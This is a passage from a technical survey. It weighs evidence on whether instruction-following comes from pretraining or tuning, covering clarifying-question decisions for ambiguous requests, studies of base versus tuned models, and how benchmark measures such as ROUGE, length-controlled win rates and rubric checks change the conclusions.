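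But a few bits can still be enough to determine which rule a learner follows. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, consider a learner choosing between $m$ equally likely rules. An example consistent with only one of them removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty, or 10 bits if there are 1,024 rules. They illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" Depending on the task, "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" could all be correct responses, and one example may show which kind is wanted.

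(They also argue that the average information from a yes-or-no label can exceed one bit, which conflicts with a basic result of information theory. A single unexpected label can be that informative, but an average one can't. The limit matters little for instruction tuning, where each example contains a whole response.)

A base model may similarly answer a request or not, and one demonstration could settle which it does. Donoway and colleagues see this as one reason bringing out an existing ability takes so little data. But users notice most whether the model answers at all, so people who credit tuning can cite the same few bits as evidence.

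*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) had a small model improve its responses to science, maths and coding problems by asking a more capable model yes-or-no questions. With ten answers or fewer, the small model closed 23% to 72% of the gap between them on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. This shows that a few bits can make a large difference to a model that can already write and revise a solution. However, the small model needs new answers for every problem, so the same ten bits do not adapt it to a whole task.

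Donoway and colleagues propose a measure of their own that looks at how learning proceeds as well as how much information it takes. They add up how badly the model predicts each training example just before learning from it, and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ under $\theta_{i-1}$, the weights before training on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new data. The result, excess description length, estimates how much the model has learned that carries over to new examples. If tuning only brings out an ability the model already has, excess description length per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows. If tuning teaches something new, it may rise at first, because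 the model has to train on several parts of a skill before it can use any of them.

This offers a way to tell elicitation from teaching without deciding how many bits count as few. But the result depends on the training method, and learning a format can cause an early drop unrelated to the skill. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several kinds of task, including instruction following. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example can sometimes be enough.

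The best evidence that the measure tracks what a model already knows comes from an experiment that changed what a model knew. Donoway and colleagues report that after they taught a model multiplication in one notation, the information required for a related task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and adapting the model to that task began to look like elicitation instead of teaching.

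## Ambiguous and underspecified requests

Most of the experiments so far used requests that made the user's intent clear, but many real requests don't. A request is underspecified if it omits something the requester cares about, and ambiguous if it has two or more plausible readings that call for different responses. To handle either kind well, a model has to notice that there are several readings, judge how likely each is, and then choose whether to answer, cover more than one reading, or ask the user.

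A model may learn to interpret ambiguous requests and to decide how to respond to them at different stages of training. Predicting text requires good guesses about what people mean, so a model could learn during pretraining to notice and weigh a request's possible meanings. Deciding how to respond also depends on how badly a mistake would affect the user, which the pretraining loss doesn't measure. InstructGPT's demonstrations probably taught little about this decision either, since its labelers skipped prompts whose task was very unclear.

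### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule is to ask when

$$(1-p)\times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the most likely reading is right, $L$ is the loss from a wrong answer and $c$ is the cost of asking.

Suppose that on a Wednesday someone tells an assistant to "move my meeting with Anna to next Friday". That could mean in two days or in nine. Say the assistant gives the later date a 70% chance, the wrong date would waste an hour, and a question would take the user half a minute to answer. The expected loss from acting at once is

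$$(1-0.7)\times 60 = 18\ \text{minutes},$$

so the assistant should ask. It would have to be more than 99% sure of the date before acting at once became the better choice.

If the user had wanted the weather forecast for next Friday, $p$ would be the same, but a wrong answer might waste only a minute. The expected loss would be 0.3 minutes, less than the time a question would take, so the assistant should answer. It would do better still to give both forecasts, which would take the user a few seconds to read. It can't hedge about the meeting by putting it on both days. However well it estimated $p$, an assistant that always asks would ask needlessly about the forecast, and one that never asks would guess about the meeting when it should ask.

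The rule assumes that asking always reveals what the user wants. *CAPTURE* (2026) derives a version for users whose replies are wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. In this notation, it is $(1-p)L > c+\varepsilon L$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the expected loss from asking about the meeting rises from 0.5 to 3.5 minutes, still far less than the 18 minutes expected without asking.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a general method for deciding when to ask a question. The assistant works out how good its best action would be after each possible reply, averages over the replies, and checks whether the improvement over acting now outweighs the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no value as information if no reply could change what the assistant does. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) had already used this approach to rank clarifying questions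 on a technical help forum. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies a similar calculation to people, predicting that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss.

### Several readings inside a base model

There is some evidence that base models give several readings of an ambiguous phrase and that instruction tuning reduces this variety. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how base and instruction-tuned models translate ambiguous Chinese phrases, including one that can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B produced the two translations about equally often, but after instruction tuning most models strongly favoured one reading.

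These phrases come from a case study, so they don't show how common the pattern is. An even split may also be a poor estimate of $p$. If nearly all Chinese readers would take the phrase one way, the tuned model's preference may be closer to the truth.

Calibration is a better test of whether a model can estimate $p$. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) cites earlier findings that base models tend to be well calibrated and lose this calibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback. If so, the base model estimates $p$ better than the tuned model, even though the tuned model is the one that has to act on the estimate. But those findings concern whether answers are correct, and a model can be unsure of its answer to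 a clear question because it doesn't know the facts.

*FinInteract* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of four open models to identify what type of ambiguity a finance question contained. The probes worked on the larger models and on their base versions, so instruction tuning probably didn't create the representation of ambiguity, though a probe can find information that a model never uses. The tuned models did ask clarifying questions, one of them in 72% of cases, but often still failed to answer correctly afterward.

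Tuned models may also fail to act on ambiguity that they can identify when asked. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could tell to some extent whether a question was ambiguous when the prompt required them to decide, but by default they rarely asked for clarification. They asked even less often when the prompt included retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

### Working out which task is meant

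On this evidence, a model learns to judge the possible readings of a request in pretraining and learns what to do about them, if at all, in tuning. An experiment on older models complicates that division. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark in which a model sorts sentences into X and Y according to a rule. At first, two rules fit the examples. If "The hawk is in the canyon" is an X and "The director is in the museum" is a Y, X could stand for animals or for outdoor places. The label on "The hiker is in the meadow" then shows which rule is right.

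In one test, the prompt contained two labelled sentences that fitted two possible rules, and an instruction that either stated the right rule or left it out. When the instruction stated the rule, people scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks, and OpenAI's largest tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The untuned davinci, with 175 billion parameters, and the smaller tuned models did relatively poorly.

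In another test, the instruction left out the rule, and the model or person had to infer it from up to 20 labelled sentences. The tuned model text-davinci-002 beat the human participants, while the untuned davinci did worse. Neither size nor tuning had a consistent effect on its own. The smaller untuned model, curie, beat davinci, and tuning made curie worse.

OpenAI had not published the sizes or training data of its tuned models, so tuning may not be the only difference between them and davinci. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of the tuning data had contained ambiguous instructions with worked examples. To see whether such data could explain the gap, they tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks, each with 4 to 20 labelled sentences, and tested it on the other two. The tuned davinci caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to overtake it on the first eight sentences.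 Davinci didn't improve when they tuned it on unambiguous versions of the same data.

The small number of prompts suggests that tuning elicited an ability davinci already had, as it did with LIMA. But the failed control sets this skill apart from ordinary instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues could get a base model to answer general requests by tuning it on poems, whereas davinci learned to choose between rules only from data that required it to choose. Practice with the format was not enough to bring out whatever davinci had learned in pretraining about weighing evidence. However, the result covers only one base model and six artificial tasks, and the model could not ask for clarification.

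In a more practical test, Tamkin and colleagues also had text-davinci-002 write commands that create storage on Amazon's servers. Both worked examples used Japanese names and a server region in Japan. Given a new name, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another, and it switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example made its choices almost perfect for other names of the same origin. A user who saw only one of these commands could easily miss that the model had guessed.

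### Requirements that nobody states

Every request leaves something out, and asking about every gap would be tiresome, so a model has to fill most of them with sensible defaults. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often tuned models do this. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three applications: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The travel adviser, for instance, might need to warn users about the weather. Each prompt stated 10 of its application's 20 requirements, and a script or a language model checked the responses against all 20.

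Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This happened for 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply only in some situations, such as weather warnings. GPT-4o, one of the three models tested, had also proposed many of the requirements, so some of them may describe what such models do anyway.

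The defaults were also unstable. Results varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another for unstated requirements as for stated ones. Between successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

Yang and colleagues attribute the good guesses, particularly those about format, to post-training. They didn't test any base models, so this is an interpretation. It is plausible for format, since successive versions of a model may share much of their pretraining yet differ in their defaults. The knowledge that July can be a bad month for a boat trip presumably comes from pretraining, but tuning may change whether the model mentions it unprompted.

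Models meet a smaller share of requirements when a prompt contains many of them, so stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem of underspecification. The models tested met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time, but with 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%.

### Whether preference tuning discourages questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how often people and models check that they have understood someone. They took 100 online conversations in which a trained helper supports a person in distress, and had models write each of the helper's messages, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then identified the messages that contained a request for clarification. These made up 3.05% of the human helpers' messages, 0.35% of GPT-4's and none of GPT-3.5's.

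To find out which stage of training was responsible, they tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had tuned on human feedback. PPO is a method of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, while DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The last column of the table measures whether a model clarified at the same points as the human helper. It gives Cohen's kappa,

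$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

multiplied by 100, where $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance.

| Who wrote the messages | Messages that clarify | Agreement with a human helper |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.05% | 48.45 |
| Llama 7B, base | 3.01% | 14.47 |
| With supervised tuning | 2.24% | 14.44 |
| With supervised tuning and DPO | 2.11% | 5.19 |
| With supervised tuning and PPO | 2.58% | 6.52 |

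The base model asked for clarification almost exactly as often as people did, and each tuned version asked less often. But the differences are small. The conversations had 22 messages each, so the helpers wrote about 1,100 in all, and the drop from 3.01% to 2.11% is about ten messages. The human agreement score is also uncertain because it is based on only four clarifying questions.

The fall in agreement is more convincing, because Shaikh and colleagues found it again when they tuned Mistral 7B themselves and tested ten checkpoints from each stage. Supervised tuning had no clear effect on agreement, but agreement fell as DPO training continued (a correlation of −0.78 for clarification). The final DPO model asked for clarification slightly more often than the supervised one (0.93% versus 0.47%), though the margins of error overlap. Preference tuning therefore seems to have made the models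 worse at choosing when to ask, but its effect on how often they asked is less certain.

The preference data probably explains this. In the set used for Mistral, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. A rater who compares two responses without seeing how the conversation continues will tend to prefer the one that already contains an answer.

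Base Llama was continuing a conversation between two people, one of whom was supposed to ask questions, and base models learn to imitate such text. Its 3.01% therefore doesn't mean that a base model asks users for clarification by default. Its low agreement score suggests that it had learned roughly how often helpers ask questions but not much about when they ask them.

Prompting didn't give the model good judgment about when to ask for clarification either. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify where necessary without overdoing it, its rate of clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.16%, but its agreement with people about when to ask was slightly worse than chance.

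### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the preference data. They judge a clarifying question by whether it leads to the right answer later. Some questions in their data have several correct answers, depending on what the person meant, and others have only one. Each correct answer stands for one simulated user. The model asks its clarifying question, every simulated user replies, and the model answers each of them. The preferred response, whether a clarifying question or a direct answer, is the one that satisfies the most users. Ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

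The researchers started from base models, tuned them on about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4, and then applied DPO. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions, which measure how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
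| Always asks, DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

All three models learned to ask better questions from preferences based on outcomes than from an ordinary reward model. But part of the benefit may be unrelated to ambiguity. Llama 2's score also rose, from 25.4 to 38.3, on questions that had only one correct answer and needed no clarification. The simulated user had seen the correct answer, so its replies could contain hints, even though the researchers discarded any that stated the answer outright.

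Deciding when to ask a clarifying question proved harder than asking one. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked at random equally often. It was better at recognising when it could safely answer without asking (61.9%, compared with 55.4% at random). A separate classifier was better at spotting ambiguity, at 59.0%, but using it to decide when to ask led to slightly worse final answers. That fits the asking rule, because a question is worth asking only if the model can make good use of the reply.

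Zhang and colleagues' tuning data provides some evidence that base models can already identify the readings of an ambiguous question. To create half of the data, they sampled answers to each question from base Llama 2 and had GPT-4 write a clarifying question that would distinguish between them. Llama 2 scored 28.3 when trained on this half alone and 25.9 when trained only on the other half, which was based on readings that people had found. The difference was smaller for Llama 3 and Gemma, perhaps because the sampled answers came from Llama 2. The base model's range of answers evidently contained useful information about what to ask, though turning it into questions took GPT-4 and further training.

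### Assistants and coding agents since 2025

Newer assistants still ask for clarification too rarely by default. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B asked on at most 2% of deliberately vague requests, while two human annotators chose to ask on at least 96% of a sample of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the annotators also saw the complete version of each request, so they knew what was missing.

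Asking more questions doesn't help if the model asks them in the wrong cases. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested whether a model could identify which object a speaker meant. The instruction-tuned model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases where it didn't need to and in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.2% it reached when it never asked. After supervised tuning on ideal behaviour, it asked only in the ambiguous cases, and in all of them.

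Other attempts to teach models to ask for clarification through supervised tuning have had mixed results. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), models almost always answered ambiguous questions directly before tuning. After tuning, they took the right action on 68% to 71% of ambiguous questions, with hardly any loss on clear ones, but their final answers to ambiguous questions were still often wrong.

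In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), which used open-ended writing tasks, supervised tuning lowered Qwen 2.5's score from 0.50 to 0.46, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.65. A model can probably learn what to ask from demonstrations when the missing information is always of the same kind, such as which object someone means. In open-ended writing, the missing information could be anything, so copying someone else's questions helps less. Supervised tuning on clarification can also lower performance on other tasks, as *When and What to Ask* (2026) found on a health benchmark.

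Coding agents write and change software with little supervision, so a wrong guess can waste a lot of work. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from real software problems and found that agents struggled to tell the incomplete descriptions from the complete ones. When agents interacted with a simulated user about an incomplete description, their performance improved by up to 74%. Failing to notice missing information therefore greatly hurt their performance, since they could use the information well once they had it.

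A prompt can bring out part of the skill. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that telling search agents to look for ambiguity and ask about it generally helped, but their behaviour remained unreliable. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), simple prompts changed how models balanced speed against finding out what the user meant. Some prompts made the models more efficient, and others made them more accurate.

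Few of these studies include base models, and the most recent ones still leave them out. *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, tests nine current coding models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but no base models. Shaikh and colleagues' Llama experiment is still one of the few direct comparisons of how often base and tuned models clarify. No study has adapted the URIAL experiment to clarification by giving a base model a few examples of well-timed questions in its prompt and testing whether it then asks at the right moments.

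The closest recent comparison is about inferring what a user wants rather than asking. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B to write out the user's underlying goal before answering. The instruction-tuned versions learned faster, but after training they were only about 2% ahead on average, so the base models could learn the skill almost as well. Both versions needed the reinforcement learning to reach this level, so the result doesn't show how much of the skill the base models had at the start.

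## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Some of the disagreement over pretraining and tuning comes from differences in what researchers measured. Hewitt et al. and Lin et al. both tested the base model Llama-2-7B, and their figures for it range from 2.4% to 80.4%.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a version tuned on LIMA's examples | 2.4% | 50% by definition |
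| Agreement with the chat version's top token | 77.7% | 100% by definition |
| Ranking the right response above a response to another instruction | 80.4% | 77.4% |

These figures are compatible because they come from different tasks. For the win rate, the model had to write a whole response from the request alone, which shows what it does by default. For the token comparison, it only had to continue the chat model's answer, which mostly tests knowledge and language. The ranking test required no writing and measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to a fitting response than to an unfitting one.

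Whether tuning appears to help depends on the measure. Tuning on LIMA's examples improved the model enormously by win rate but made it three points worse by ranking. None of the three figures measures elicitation, because measuring it requires changing something and seeing what the model then does, as Hewitt and colleagues did with their handwritten rules and response tuning.

### Choosing among fixed answers

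Many benchmarks have a fixed set of answers and count the one the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Suppose a base model reads two sentences and a yes-or-no question. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.04% and "no" 0.01%, and the other 99.95% goes to other text, such as another question. If "yes" is correct, the model is scored as correct, though it would write either answer only about once in 2,000 attempts.

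T0's developers restricted it to the permitted answers when they scored it, and Kung and Peng found that T0 did much better with this restriction. A base model is usually even less likely than T0 to write a permitted answer, so it should benefit more from the restriction.

Tests with fixed answers can also miss large differences between tuned models. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, LLaMA's MMLU score was almost the same after tuning on Flan 2022 as after tuning on users' chatbot conversations, but the two tuned models' win rates differed greatly.

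### Matching a reference answer

Other benchmarks compare what a model writes with a reference answer. A common form of ROUGE-L, the score used for Super-NaturalInstructions, is

$$F=\frac{2L}{n+m},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of words in the response and the reference, and $L$ is the length of the longest word sequence they share. Suppose the question is who sang a certain song and the reference answer is "Frank Sinatra".

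| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Frank Sinatra | 1.00 |
| Frank Capra | 0.50 |
| Frank Sinatra sang it in the film | 0.44 |
| Frank Sinatra, followed by 40 words of further questions | 0.09 |

The wrong name scores higher than the correct sentence. The last response is typical of a base model that gives the correct answer but then keeps writing, and tuning it only to stop after the answer would raise its score from 0.09 to 1.00. This partly explains why GPT-3's score rose so much when researchers tuned it on its own outputs. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives a point only for the reference answer, so even the correct sentence would score zero.

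A large gain on a measure that rewards a particular form of answer may show only that instruction tuning taught the model that form. Such a measure can also understate the effect of tuning, because a model that has learned to reply in friendly paragraphs loses points when the correct answer is two words long.

### Style in win rates

Win rates avoid this problem because a judge can accept any wording, but judges also respond to style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. They used up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better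 than ChatGPT's.

The researchers were surprised at first by how good the responses looked. They then compared the style of the responses with ChatGPT's. The last column shows how closely a second ChatGPT response to the same prompt resembled the first.

| Measure of style | LLaMA, untuned | Tuned on 20 million tokens | Tuned on 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
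| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The tuned models' answers had become almost as similar to ChatGPT's in these respects as ChatGPT's answers were to each other, but they were much less accurate. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but everything it said about the differences was wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, tuning lowered the score of the 7-billion-weight LLaMA from 17 to 10 and the score of the 13-billion-weight version from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31.

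Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers missed the errors because the answers sounded confident. When GPT-4 was the judge, its ratings showed the same trends. They also found that adding more tuning data soon stopped improving the ratings, while using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores. They therefore attribute most of a model's capabilities to pretraining and see tuning as a way to get the model to use its own knowledge.

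The drop on Natural Questions probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge, because the test is scored by exact match and the tuning data consisted of long conversational answers. When the researchers instead tuned on about 6,000 short questions with answers of a few words, the scores rose to 22 and 27. Some of that gain may have come from learning the format. The researchers suspect a tension between conversational training data and such benchmarks.

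The crowd workers in this study may have been responding to more than style. The tuned models stayed on task, while the untuned ones often failed to follow instructions, so tuning did improve instruction following. But if intent includes wanting a true answer, as it did for Ouyang and colleagues, a fluent wrong answer does what the request states without giving the person what they wanted. The win rates were therefore a better guide to instruction following than to intent following.

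### Length, judges and opponents

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much length alone can change a win rate. They compared a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo with itself, changing only the instructions about length. The model won 22.9% of comparisons with its ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

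To correct for this, they fit a model of the judge's decisions that separates quality from length. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each instruction, it is

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(q+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, $q$ is the difference in quality, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how much the judge favours length. The corrected win rate sets $\Delta$ to zero. Suppose that a model gives somewhat worse answers than its opponent ($q=-0.4$), that its answers are longer by $s$, and that $\phi=1$. Its raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.4+0.76)$, or 59%. The corrected rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the correction turns an apparent winner into a loser.

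In the test with GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of anonymous responses, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, though, the improvement could be due to chance ($p=0.07$).

The correction deals only with length and leaves other biases, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own writing. Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged its own answers. All three judges still ranked the five models they compared in the same order.

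Hewitt and colleagues used length-controlled win rates, so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the success of response tuning. A preference for an assistant's style still could, since response tuning teaches style more directly than anything else. The human comparisons between LIMA and Alpaca did not correct for length, though LIMA was trained on much longer responses than Alpaca was.

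A win rate also depends on the opponent. The instruction-tuned Alpaca 7B won 2.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before the length correction and 5.9% after it. Base Llama-2-7B won a similar 2.4% against its own tuned version, even though the base model, unlike Alpaca, usually doesn't try to answer a request. A very low win rate can therefore mean either that a model doesn't follow instructions or that it follows them less well than a much stronger model.

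### Constraints checked by a program

IFEval scores responses with a program instead of a judge, but the program doesn't check whether a response answers the request. Random words can satisfy an instruction to avoid commas or stay under a word limit. This helps explain how Vergara-Browne and colleagues got an IFEval score of 26.6% from a model that started with random weights, more than a third of the pretrained version's best score.

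Newer constraints are harder to meet by accident, but the program still checks only whether the response meets them. Yoon and colleagues had three language models rate how well leading models answered the requests in IFBench. All the models answered well without the constraints, but quality fell when the constraints were added, especially for the models that satisfied the most constraints. In the example with DeepSeek V4 Pro and the five numbers, the rating fell from 9.33 out of 10 to 2.00. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since an odd constraint can make any answer worse. Yet Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes widely used comparisons of models, bases its instruction-following score entirely on IFBench's constraints.

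Training on constraints also does little to raise scores on broader tests. Yoon and colleagues used three benchmarks that list the requirements of each request and have a language model check them. Models trained with reinforcement learning on constraints beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. With the researchers' correction, which also rewards responses that fit the request, they beat them in 40. Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.1% on one of these benchmarks before training, 12.4% after the ordinary training, and 19.3% after training with the correction.

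### Written requirements and longer conversations

He, Li and colleagues (2025) designed that benchmark, *AdvancedIF*, to combine the precision of a checklist with the range of real requests. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric, a list of up to 20 criteria for a good response. A language model checks the criteria one by one, and a response passes only if it meets them all. The prompts include single requests with at least six instructions, conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and conversations governed by a system prompt, in which a developer sets rules in advance.

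| Model, with reasoning | Single request | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only prompts on which another model had failed. In one respect, this test comes closer to measuring intent than InstructGPT's did, because the person who wrote the request also wrote the criteria. OpenAI's labelers had to guess what a stranger wanted. But the writers avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, so a high score doesn't show that a model handles unclear requests well.

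More recent models still fail many such tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of up to ten turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on constraints that a program can check, meeting all of them in 48.4% of tasks, while the average was 25.1%. Scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5% on a separate set of tasks with rubrics, which cover requirements such as keeping a persona. Models released since then may score higher.

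Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rubric score, but it had several advantages. It wrote the tasks, the researchers kept only those it could solve, and it was one of the three judges. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The scoring rule matters even more, because the same model can score much higher on individual rubric items than on fully successful responses. The models met 90.6% of individual items, but a task had 6.8 items on average. A model that met each item independently with that probability would pass only $0.906^{6.8}$, or about half, of such tasks.

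Benchmarks with several turns test whether models keep following instructions throughout a conversation, which single requests can't test. *MultiChallenge* (2025) found that leading models followed instructions well in a single exchange but less well over a whole conversation. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) cites a test based on IFEval in which the best model's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns. Xu and colleagues found that adding constraints lowered the pass rate, from 33.4% with one to 12.5% with three. Models met early constraints as often as recent ones, and conversations of ten turns were no harder than those of four, so forgetting may not be the cause of the decline.

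### Each side under a different measure

Several of the main findings look different under another measure. The first three findings below support instruction tuning as the source of the ability, and the last three support pretraining.

| Finding | Measure behind it | Result on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on many academic tasks improves unseen ones (FLAN, T0) | Accuracy on held-out tasks | On customers' requests, GPT-3 tuned on this data did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt |
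| Tuning on users' requests makes models more helpful (InstructGPT) | Labelers' preferences | InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints more often but got worse at translation |
| More tuning data keeps helping (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Accuracy, including on maths | GPT-4o usually preferred a model tuned on LIMA's examples to a maths-tuned one that solved three times as many problems |
| A thousand examples are enough (LIMA) | People's preferences | LIMA often ignored a requested structure until it had six more examples |
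| A prompt is enough (URIAL) | Ratings, mostly of answers to single requests | On follow-up questions, tuned versions did better for all nine base models |
| Responses without requests are enough (response tuning) | Length-controlled win rate | Models met 60% to 74% of listed requirements, compared with 68% to 79% after instruction tuning |

FLAN and T0's gains on unseen tasks are real, and T0's go beyond format, but they don't support the broader claim that this kind of tuning teaches a model to follow users' requests in general. The evidence for InstructGPT's advantage is stronger, because the advantage appears in how well the model follows constraints as well as in preference ratings. The third result is better evidence about GPT-4o as a judge than about tuning, since few users would want the wrong answer to a maths problem.

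LIMA and URIAL, which support the pretraining view, do well at giving broadly suitable answers to single requests but less well at meeting exact requirements and handling later turns. Preference judgments are also least informative in these areas, because a judge may not count the words or remember an instruction from three messages earlier.

Neither He and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested base models, so the new rubric benchmarks can't settle the dispute. The closest evidence comes from An and colleagues, who found that the untuned Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of listed requirements, the response-tuned version 69% and the instruction-tuned version 77%. By this count, response tuning produced 80% of the gain from instruction tuning.

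That share depends on the scoring rule. Suppose every request had five requirements, each met or missed independently, and a response passed only if it met them all. The pass rates would be

$$0.36^5=0.6\%,\qquad 0.69^5=15.6\%,\qquad 0.77^5=27.1\%.$$

Response tuning would then achieve only 57% of the gain, although the models and their responses would be exactly the same.
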